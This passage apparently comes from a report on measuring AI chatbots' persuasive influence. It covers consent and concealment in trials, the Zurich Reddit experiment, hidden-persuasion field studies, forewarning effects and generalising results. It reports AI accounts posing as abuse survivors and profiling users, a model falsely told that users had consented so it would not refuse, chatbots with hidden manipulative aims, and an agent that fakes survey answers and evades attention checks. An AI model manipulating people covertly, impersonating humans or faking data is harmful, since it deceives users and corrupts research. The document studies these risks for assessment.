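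The US regulation *Protection of Human Subjects*, known as the Common Rule, gives these principles legal force. An institutional review board, a committee with at least one non-scientist and one outsider, may waive or alter consent if it finds that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
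2. the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it without identifiable private information, if they use any;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
5. participants will get further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The Common Rule covers research that the federal government conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A chatbot trial that a company pays for itself will often fall outside the rule, and the company then follows these standards only if it chooses to or another law requires it.

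European data-protection law applies to both companies and universities. Under it, researchers may use data about political opinions, ethnic origin or health only with explicit consent or on another listed ground, such as a legal exemption for research. The European Union's AI Act also requires informed consent when "high-risk" systems are tested in real-world conditions before release, except in law enforcement. High-risk systems include those intended to influence how people vote, but usually not general-purpose chatbots.

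### How much researchers can conceal

At one extreme, researchers conceal almost nothing. Participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of the study by Costello and colleagues, describes a consent form warning that information in the study might be inaccurate. The researchers did not hide that participants were talking to an AI, and everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving. This approach suits open persuasion, but it can't set an upper limit on influence that people do not suspect.

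Researchers can also get consent to a study that they describe incompletely. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether the persuader was an AI or an elite debater. They also avoided asking participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

At the end of the experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz-takers learned whether their persuader had been human or AI. They also learned the correct answers, except to questions about future events. The experiment took place on February 10, 2025, and the researchers collected the outcomes of those events two weeks later, so the debriefing could not correct a false forecast that a persuader had encouraged.

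Researchers can conceal more if participants agree in advance to be deceived. The Common Rule exempts some of these studies from most of its requirements. To qualify, researchers must tell participants that they will be unaware of the study's true purpose or misled about it, and the study must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. A ten-minute chat about taxes might qualify, but eight weeks of hidden steering would need full review. People who have agreed to be deceived may also be warier than ordinary users. Giving the control group the same warning keeps the comparison fair but doesn't remove this wariness.

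Google DeepMind's nine experiments are a good example of the middle ground. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health experiments that they were trying out new AI platforms. In the finance experiments, a "Historical Market Replay" supposedly decided the return on staked bonuses, but no replay took place. In the policy experiments, the researchers led participants to believe that local non-profits were partners in the study. These organisations were invented, and participants could not look them up because they could not leave the browser window.

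After the experiment, every participant went through a debriefing with a video, written explanations and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A review board within the company, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study. The quiz is useful because many people click through a page of text without reading it. Passing it shows that a participant understood the explanation, but their opinion may not have returned to what it was before the experiment. Researchers could check this by asking for their opinion again after the debriefing.

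Debriefing can also distort the result if participants may then withdraw their data. Suppose a chatbot moves 50 people in a group of 1,000 by 40 points and has no effect on the rest, so the average effect is 2 points. If half of those 50 are upset to learn what happened and withdraw, the average among the remaining 975 is only about 1 point. Developers should let people withdraw, but they need to report how many did so in each group.

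A consent waiver allows the most concealment, because participants agree to nothing beforehand. Researchers who study behaviour on a live platform often want one, since a consent form would tell users that someone is watching them. Debriefing afterwards is not automatic either. University of Pittsburgh guidance lets its review board consider debriefing inappropriate if it would cause an unreasonable risk of harm without some benefit. For example, telling people that a chatbot had singled them out as lonely might hurt them more than the conversation did, but if they aren't told, they may go on believing what the chatbot said.

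### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich went further than any of these arrangements allow. They tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments.

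The accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being a victim of statutory rape at 15, one that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second AI model used the posting history of the person who started the discussion to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could appeal to them.

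Users did not know they were in an experiment, that the accounts were AI, that the life stories were invented or that a model had profiled them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling instructions, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, presumably so that it would not refuse.

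The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. The moderators made it public in April 2025. They said in their announcement (*META*, 2025, in the AI Incident Database) that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. They asked for an apology and that the results not be published. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

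The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding. The committee now plans to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before researchers experiment on them.

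The researchers had serious arguments for the study. Users of the forum ask for arguments against their own views, which made it unusually well suited to a test of persuasion. Telling users that a comment came from an AI would have made the study unfeasible. The researchers said that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Bhaskar (2025) reports in *CMV subreddit infiltrated by bots for an unethical university experiment* that they also told Engadget the potential benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

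Some of this defence is weak. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a careful check for harm. Labelling each comment would have ended the concealment, but asking the moderators for permission would only have risked a refusal. The Belmont Report distinguishes disclosure that would invalidate a study from disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator. The researchers could also have recruited Reddit users who agreed that they might meet undisclosed AI accounts over the following months. Those users would have been less typical of the forum, but they could have chosen whether to take part.

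Critics also saw harm to people who never spoke to the accounts. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they did not. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI comments, argues that rules based on individual consent can fail to cover this kind of damage to a community. It suggests consulting communities in advance and banning impersonation in places meant for debate.

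The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using their data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. A draft had already circulated. Its main result, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, was that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans. Even if published, the study would have had limited use for assurance, because it compared the AI with human commenters rather than with no AI comment.

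### Why trials measure mild outcomes

Researchers may not knowingly lead participants into ruin, even if the participants have signed a consent form. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in experiments on people is indefensible, so they use mild signs of influence, such as small donations and imaginary investments, as proxies for harm.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A trial that avoids significant harm cannot directly measure whether a system causes it, even though this is the harm that most worries the public.

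A developer who uses a trial of small donations to estimate how many people would lose their savings has to assume a ratio between the two, because the trial doesn't measure it. Suppose the trial shows that a chatbot makes at most 2 in every 100 people give away a few pounds. If one person would lose their savings for every 100 who would make the small donation, up to 60,000 of 300 million users could lose theirs. If the ratio is one in 10,000, the figure is up to 600.

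A trial that measures a mild outcome could overstate or understate the danger of severe harm. It may overstate it because people may think harder and consult their families when their savings are at stake. But a real manipulator can spend months on one person, choose someone in distress and use threats that no review board would approve. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, effects on people's opinions did not reliably predict effects on whether they signed, and predicting severe harm from signatures would be a much larger extrapolation.

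Researchers can narrow the gap somewhat. They could vary the bonus at stake, for instance from £1 to £100, and see whether the chatbot's influence shrinks as the amount grows. They could also test persuasion towards something beneficial, such as booking a recommended health check, where success does not hurt the participant. Both approaches still require an assumption about severe harm, but a developer could state it and give some evidence for it.

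### Is releasing a chatbot also an experiment?

A company can give a new chatbot to millions of people without asking a review board, while a university may need the board's approval to give it to 500 people and withhold it from another 500. The company's release has no control group that could reveal harm, and nobody debriefs the users.

The legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer has argued that people judge experiments too harshly compared with untested policies. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants and found that people often objected to randomly comparing two policies even when they would have accepted giving either one to everyone without a test. The Belmont Report offers some support for testing early, since it recommends formal research on radically new medical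 procedures to find out whether they are safe. However, the commission that wrote it declined to set policy for social experiments, because their problems may differ substantially from those of medicine.

Meyer's argument concerns comparisons between two acceptable options, so it does not excuse the Reddit experiment. Posing as a rape survivor to win an argument would be wrong even without random assignment. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found in *Critical Condition* that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. If that is right, objections to a trial of a manipulative chatbot may be objections to the chatbot itself. If users are poorly protected when AI systems are released, that is a reason to regulate releases rather than to relax the rules on research.

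Another reply is that users choose a chatbot for their own purposes and can stop, whereas the Reddit users had no choice. This is fair for influence that people notice, but much less convincing for influence they do not notice, because they cannot decline it.

Testing is easiest to justify when the system is an ordinary assistant that participants would probably use anyway, because the trial adds little risk to their daily lives and needs little concealment. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use the assistant or go without it for several weeks. The consent form could explain that the study examines how the assistant affects opinions and decisions, without naming the topics, and the researchers could mix the relevant questions with many others.

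## Experiments in which the influence was hidden

Kalla tested hidden influence in conditions close to everyday use. The eight-week experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion:** a custom-built chatbot that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- **No persuasion:** an unmodified chatbot.
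- **Open persuasion:** the unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (21 points). Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they place people in persuasive conversations, which a chatbot cannot force on its users.

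The open conversation had a large effect, so the trial could detect a change of opinion. Because the chatbot argued against each person's own view, shifts in opposite political directions do not cancel out in the average.

### How large the hidden effect could be

The number of participants gives an approximate upper confidence bound. Suppose that the three groups were equal in size, with about 1,053 people each, and that nobody dropped out. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then √(2/1,053) ≈ 0.044 standard deviations. If attitudes before the trial explained 45% of the variation in the later ones, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed in their planning, adjusting for them would cut it to 0.032, and the 95% upper bound would be

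0.034 + 1.645 × 0.032 ≈ 0.087 standard deviations.

The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger adjustments. The last column assumes that people divide about evenly on the yes-or-no question.

| Variation explained by earlier attitudes | Standard error | Upper bound (standard deviations) | Upper bound (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.106 | 4.6 |
| 45% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 3.7 |
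| 75% | 0.022 | 0.070 | 2.8 |

If a fifth of the participants had dropped out, the bound in the middle row would rise from 0.087 to about 0.093. Under any of these assumptions, the hidden effect was far smaller than the effect of the open conversation. The trial would meet a limit of 0.2 standard deviations but not a limit of 0.05, and the chatbot could still have changed the answers of three or four people in every hundred.

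### People who never raised the topic

Kalla's chatbot argued only when the policy came up. Participants who never discussed the policy heard no arguments from it but still count in the average effect of 0.034. If a share q of the participants discussed the policy and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the average effect on those who discussed it was 0.034/q.

| Share who discussed the policy | Average effect on them | Upper bound, scaled up from everyone | Upper bound, comparing only those who discussed it |
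|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The same average could result if everyone discussed the policy and hidden persuasion hardly worked, or if only one person in ten discussed it and hidden persuasion moved that person about as much as the open conversation would have. These possibilities lead to very different conclusions about a user who often talks politics with a chatbot.

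The last column shows how researchers can get a tighter bound from the same trial by comparing only the people in each group who raised the policy. This comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment because the hidden persuader behaves like the unmodified chatbot until the policy first comes up, so the assigned group cannot affect who raises it. It also leaves out people the chatbot could not have affected, who only add noise. A developer who runs such a trial should publish this comparison and the share of participants who raised the policy, as well as the overall average.

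### One policy and one chatbot

A trial on one economic policy provides little evidence about other topics. If the effects of hidden persuasion vary across topics with a standard deviation of 0.05, then under the middle assumption above, Kalla's result would give an upper bound of about 0.13 for the average topic and 0.16 for another topic picked at random. The 0.05 figure is a guess, because an experiment on a single topic cannot measure how much the effects differ between topics.

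*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in experiments with 19,145 participants, and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A chatbot's instructions may matter even more than the choice of model. Kalla's chatbot waited for an opening, but someone who wanted to influence an election could tell a chatbot to raise the subject unprompted. That would be easier to notice but would also reach many more people.

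### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

Other experiments hide the influence but make sure everyone encounters it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to another that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

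The slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. To reduce demand effects, the researchers did not ask the main opinion question right after the writing task. They used a strong slant because they wanted to know what such an assistant could do. With weaker instructions, the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a reminder of its assigned position before the writer's latest sentence. The experiment therefore does not show how much an ordinary assistant's accidental leanings matter.

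Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two further experiments with 2,582 participants. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, even when participants did not accept the suggested text, and most participants were unaware of the bias. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and the shift was roughly 0.5 points on a 1–5 scale. That is equivalent to about 12.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

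A hidden influence can clearly still be strong. These participants had to spend time on the topic with the assistant's arguments in front of them, and they answered the survey in the same session. Kalla's participants could go eight weeks without mentioning the policy. This difference in exposure probably explains much of the gap between the results, though the tasks and topics also differ.

### What a warning does to persuasion

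In most trials, participants know more than the target of a hidden campaign would. Experiments on forewarning (telling people beforehand that someone will try to influence them) give some idea of how much this knowledge changes the measurements. They keep the chatbot's task the same and randomly vary what participants know about it.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among participants who were not warned and by 0.86 points among those who were, a 28% smaller shift (95% interval 16% to 40%). Of the warned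 participants, 22.1% completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% of the others. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that developers and others can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), even though it did not mention a political party. The percentage depends on how one combines the results. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.1, only about a quarter of the pooled 8.4-point shift without a warning.

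In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave one group the general warning and also told them which side the AI would take. Persuasion fell by an estimated 3.5 points in this group and 3.2 points among people who saw only the general warning. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the extra detail could matter. But if a general warning is enough, a consent form could weaken persuasion even without naming the topic or the AI's position.

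Warnings during the conversation produced the largest reduction. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Tags then marked the replies that used manipulative tactics, and those participants could open an explanation of each tactic and the aim it might serve.

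Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.3. People who saw no disclosures gave the chatbot an average of 5.0 out of 7 for good intentions, compared with 3.5 among people who saw them.

The 78% reduction could be an underestimate. Participants discussed statements that they had rated among the least true and were least sure about. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing has happened in between. If this accounted for 2 points in each group, the disclosures would have removed 90% of the chatbot's real effect. On the other hand, few real warnings could be as accurate as these tags, which came from the chatbot's own record of the tactics it planned to use. When Smith and colleagues tried a separate AI model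 as a detector, it hardly agreed with human judges.

### Correcting for consent

If a warning reduces an effect by a fraction r, the effect without the warning is the measured effect divided by 1 − r. Suppose a developer warns everyone in a trial and obtains an upper bound of 2 points on a chatbot's effect. The table shows what the bound would be without the warning, using the reduction from each experiment. The third row comes from the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which a chatbot's persuasive effect fell by half when people could read its instructions.

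| What participants learned | Reduction in the shift | Corrected bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is biased against their party | 28% | 2.8 |
| AI can be prompted to persuade | 48% | 3.8 |
| This chatbot's goal and instructions | 50% | 4.0 |
| This chatbot's tactics, as it used them | 78% | 9.1 |

The corrected figures ignore the uncertainty in the reduction, so a proper 95% bound would be higher. They also assume that a consent form affects people as much as an explicit warning does, which is usually too pessimistic. Many consent forms are much less explicit. The unwarned participants in these experiments had also agreed to take part in research, so the experiments measure the effect of adding a warning to ordinary consent. The correction fits best when researchers tell participants outright that the AI will try to persuade them, as Lin and colleagues did in their election experiments.

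Consent may also have the opposite effect. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, an account of an earlier chatbot experiment, notes that participants who know they are talking to an AI in a scientific study may consider it more neutral than they otherwise would. A developer could measure the net effect by randomly varying the consent form. One version might say that the study examines how people use AI, and another that it examines whether AI changes their opinions. Both descriptions are true, and a difference in the chatbot's effect between the two groups would show that the wording matters.

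Warnings about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the shift in the writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, according to Particle.news. One possible reason is that a warned person can argue with a chatbot but not with a word processor. Warned people reported or showed more counterarguing in both Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and the one on political bias. If this explanation is right, consent distorts trials of writing assistants less than trials of chatbots.

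### Labels that identify an AI

Telling people that they are talking to an AI has a much smaller effect than telling them what it is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label made almost no difference to persuasion, most likely because it gave people no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

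Labels on written messages give a similar result, even though readers cannot easily guess the source. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the label.

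Knowing that the other side is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought that an AI's position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion, so they may have seen little point in arguing. The effect may depend on the topic, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which people were persuaded about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

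A trial that reveals only that the chatbot is an AI therefore probably does not underestimate its influence by much. Revealing the purpose matters more, so a developer can safely tell participants in a trial that the chatbot is an AI, but should report exactly what they knew about the purpose.

### Do laboratory experiments overstate or understate the danger?

The forewarning experiments suggest that trials with informed participants understate hidden influence, whereas Kalla concludes that survey experiments overstate it. Both can be right, because they concern different steps. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. If nobody else is affected, then

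average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it.

In a laboratory experiment, nearly everyone receives the message, so the first factor, the share of people who receive it, is close to 1. In ordinary use, that share can be very small. Forewarning reduces the second factor.

Suppose an open conversation moves people by 0.36 standard deviations, hidden persuasion would move them twice as far because they are not on their guard, and one user in 20 encounters it. The average effect across all users is then 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. The laboratory result of 0.36 would be half the effect of hidden persuasion on the users who encounter it and ten times the average effect on all users. Kalla's average is equally compatible with hidden arguments that reach many people and convince hardly any of them.

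The field result can be read as reassuring about the average effect. People use chatbots mostly for their own purposes, so a slanted chatbot has few chances to argue about any particular policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, while the target of a real campaign could ignore it. Even if taking part in a study had made Kalla's participants twice as resistant, the upper bound of 0.087 would become 0.17, still less than half the effect of the open conversation. This is good evidence that one chatbot quietly opposing a policy is unlikely to cause a large swing in public opinion on it within two months.

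Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere already have access to highly persuasive AI, but that there is no evidence that it works in the real world. This argument is reasonable for open campaigns, which leave visible traces, but weaker for hidden influence. Most users of the slanted writing assistants did not notice the bias, and without a control group, an outside observer could not have separated its effect from ordinary changes of opinion.

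A cautious reading starts with the people who did discuss the policy, because hidden persuasion may have changed their views substantially. The result also sets no upper limit on the effect if the chatbot raised the topic itself, or if many people began asking chatbots how to vote.

Exposure depends most on the topic. Few people may ask a chatbot about a given economic policy, but people who want advice about their savings, health or relationships start the conversation themselves. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, participants chose from a short list the question they would be most likely to ask a chatbot. Everyone who really asks such a question receives the message, so low exposure in the general population does not protect them. Laboratory experiments may then understate the danger, because real users have had no warning. A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot does not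 steer people's savings needs a field trial that measures savings decisions, with a separate estimate for the users who asked about savings.

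## Who takes part and to whom the results apply

An upper bound from a trial applies to people like those who took part. Participants in research on AI persuasion are mostly adults from online panels, who answer surveys for money and choose which studies to join. The researchers usually choose the topic, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they assigned political issues to British adults. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most such experiments have taken place in the United States and Britain.

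A chatbot's actual users may be 15 years old, live in a country where nobody has run a trial, or have confided in it every night for a year. They choose their own topics, and nobody pays them for their attention.

The panels are also small. According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States in 2025, or roughly one American adult in 2,400. The study's first experiment recruited 5,198 participants from Prolific, equivalent to almost 5% of those users. If many research teams recruit from the same panel, some participants will already have used persuasive chatbots in earlier studies, which may make them warier than ordinary chatbot users.

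### How few people choose such conversations

The same study advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms to find out who would talk to one without being on a panel. Advertisements costing $199.74 produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. A second advertisement offered $1 for a conversation and reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 wrote anything to the chatbot, and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. A comparison of transcripts suggested the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta.

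Political campaigns have had similar trouble getting people to engage. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how some American campaigns used AI to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At most about 3 in every 1,000 targeted voters therefore engaged for that long.

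Dislike of the practice may be part of the reason. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign contact, either informational or persuasive, from either a human or an AI. People in both countries found contact from an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also expected to avoid the campaign more in future.

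Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for persuasion studies hold their beliefs less firmly than others, in which case the trials overstate the effect on the public. For an ordinary assistant, trials could instead understate the effect, because its heaviest users have chosen it over the alternatives and may trust it far more than a panel member trusts an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey.

### Carrying a result over to other people

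If researchers know how the participants differ from the users, they can partly correct for it. They divide people into groups, estimate the effect τ_g in each group g, and average these effects using each group's share w_g of the target population:

effect in the target population = Σ w_g τ_g.

If the groups' estimates are independent, the standard error is √(Σ w_g² SE_g²).

Suppose a trial with 5,000 people per arm measures a chatbot's effect on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. Of the participants, 80% use chatbots occasionally and 20% use them daily. Among the chatbot's real users, 40% are occasional users and 60% are daily users.

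| Group | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional users | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| Daily users | 4.0 | 1.12 | 5.8 |
| Everyone, weighted as in the trial | 1.6 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| Everyone, weighted as among real users | 2.8 | 0.71 | 4.0 |

The chatbot's average effect would be within a limit of 3 points among participants but would exceed it among its real users. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it then depends heavily on the small group of daily users in the trial. The reweighted estimate is only as precise as one from a trial that recruited 2,500 people per arm directly from the real users.

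The method assumes that daily users in the trial respond like daily users elsewhere. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by also weighting for age, education and prior opinion, but they cannot weight for a trait every participant shares. Everyone in the trial agreed to talk to the chatbot, so the data contain nothing about people who would have refused.

The same problem arises with a group that is missing altogether. Suppose 5% of the real users are under 18 and the trial admitted only adults. Reweighting multiplies each participant's result by their group's share of the users divided by its share of the trial, and for minors that means dividing by zero. If the adults' average effect is 2.8 points and the unknown effect on minors is τ, the average over all users is

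0.95 × 2.8 + 0.05 × τ = 2.66 + 0.05τ.

The trial gives no estimate of τ, the effect on minors, which on a 0–100 scale could in principle be anything from −100 to 100. The overall average could therefore be anything from −2.3 to 7.7 points, even before allowing for sampling error. A developer could assume that the effect on minors is at most twice the effect on adult daily users, which would limit the overall average to about 3.1 points. That assumption may be sensible, but a larger trial of adults would provide no evidence for it.

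### The same experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy, finance and health experiments with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They compared each pair of countries on four outcomes in each domain, which makes 12 tests per pair. The table shows how many of these tests found a significant difference.

| Outcome | India and Britain | India and the US | Britain and the US |
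|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Belief flipped | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Committed money | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All outcomes | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Indian participants differed from American and British participants in 22 of 24 tests, but the direction depended on the outcome. In policy and health, Indians were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

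These tests combine the people who talked to the AI with those who only read cards, so they do not show that the AI had a different effect in India. Suppose 30% of Indians and 10% of Britons would sign a petition after reading the cards, and the AI raises each figure by 5 percentage points. A much larger share of Indians would then sign, although the AI's effect would be the same in both countries. The policies discussed and the size of the bonus also differed between countries.

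A proper comparison subtracts the AI's effect in one country from its effect in the other, which takes far more people. The health experiments had about 280 people per condition in India and 390 in Britain. For an outcome that half of participants show, the difference between the two effects would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The results are a good reason not to assume that a British bound holds in India, but they give little idea of how far off that bound would be.

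### People whom trials exclude for their protection

Researchers usually leave out minors, people in a mental health crisis, and people with delusions or dementia, because some of them cannot give valid consent and others could be seriously harmed by a manipulative conversation. Akbulut and colleagues also leave mental health, companionship and romance to future work, although such users may depend most on a chatbot in these areas.

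Checks on data quality can exclude more of these people by accident. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, screened for incoherent or inattentive answers, and someone with dementia or in acute distress would be more likely to fail that screening. The choice of topic can also exclude people. Costello and colleagues studied people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory, so their results are weak evidence of how an AI affects someone already convinced of one.

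These exclusions weaken assurance more than a random loss of participants would, because researchers exclude the people they expect to be harmed most. If they are right, the upper bound estimated from the remaining participants will be too low for the people who most need protection.

Observational evidence can fill part of the gap. Researchers can use usage records and surveys to estimate what share of a chatbot's users are minors or in distress, which gives the shares w_g in the formula above. Transcripts can show how the chatbot behaves towards these users, for instance whether it agrees with a delusion or suggests seeing a doctor. A detailed case history can show how a conversation went wrong.

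None of this gives the effect τ_g, because heavy users of a chatbot differ from light users. Suppose that 10% of heavy users and 2% of light users were in crisis before they first opened the chatbot. Of people in crisis, 20% stop taking a prescribed medicine, compared with 1% of everyone else, and the chatbot does not affect either rate. Then 2.9% of heavy users and 1.4% of light users stop taking it, so the chatbot appears to double the risk. The bias can also hide harm. If people in crisis tend to abandon the chatbot, heavy users will look healthier than light users even if the chatbot makes some of them worse.

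Some experiments with children and higher-risk adults remain possible. American rules allow children to take part in minimal-risk research if a parent gives permission and the child agrees, so researchers could test an ordinary homework assistant with them. For higher-risk adults who already use a chatbot, a developer could randomly assign an extra safeguard, such as an earlier referral to a human counsellor, and give everyone else the usual protection. This exposes nobody to additional manipulation, but it measures the benefit of the safeguard, not the chatbot's total effect. Researchers could also recruit people with mild symptoms and test whether the effect grows with severity, but they would again have to assume that the trend extends to people in crisis.

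### Answers written by AI

Some of the people a trial recruits may have an AI answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys. The agent has an invented age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts. When told that humans should type 17 and AI models should type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

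The agent could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it. This is worse for assurance than inattention, which only dilutes an effect. If a share c of the participants are agents, and their answers differ between the two groups by an average of a points, the trial measures

(1 − c)τ + ca.

Suppose the chatbot's true effect is 2.4 points and 10% of participants are agents. If the agents answer the same way in both groups, the measured effect is 2.16 points. If they infer that the developer hopes to see no persuasion and report a shift of 4 points in the opposite direction, the measured effect falls to 1.76 points, below a limit of 2. In a study that seems designed to demonstrate persuasion, they would probably push the estimate up instead.

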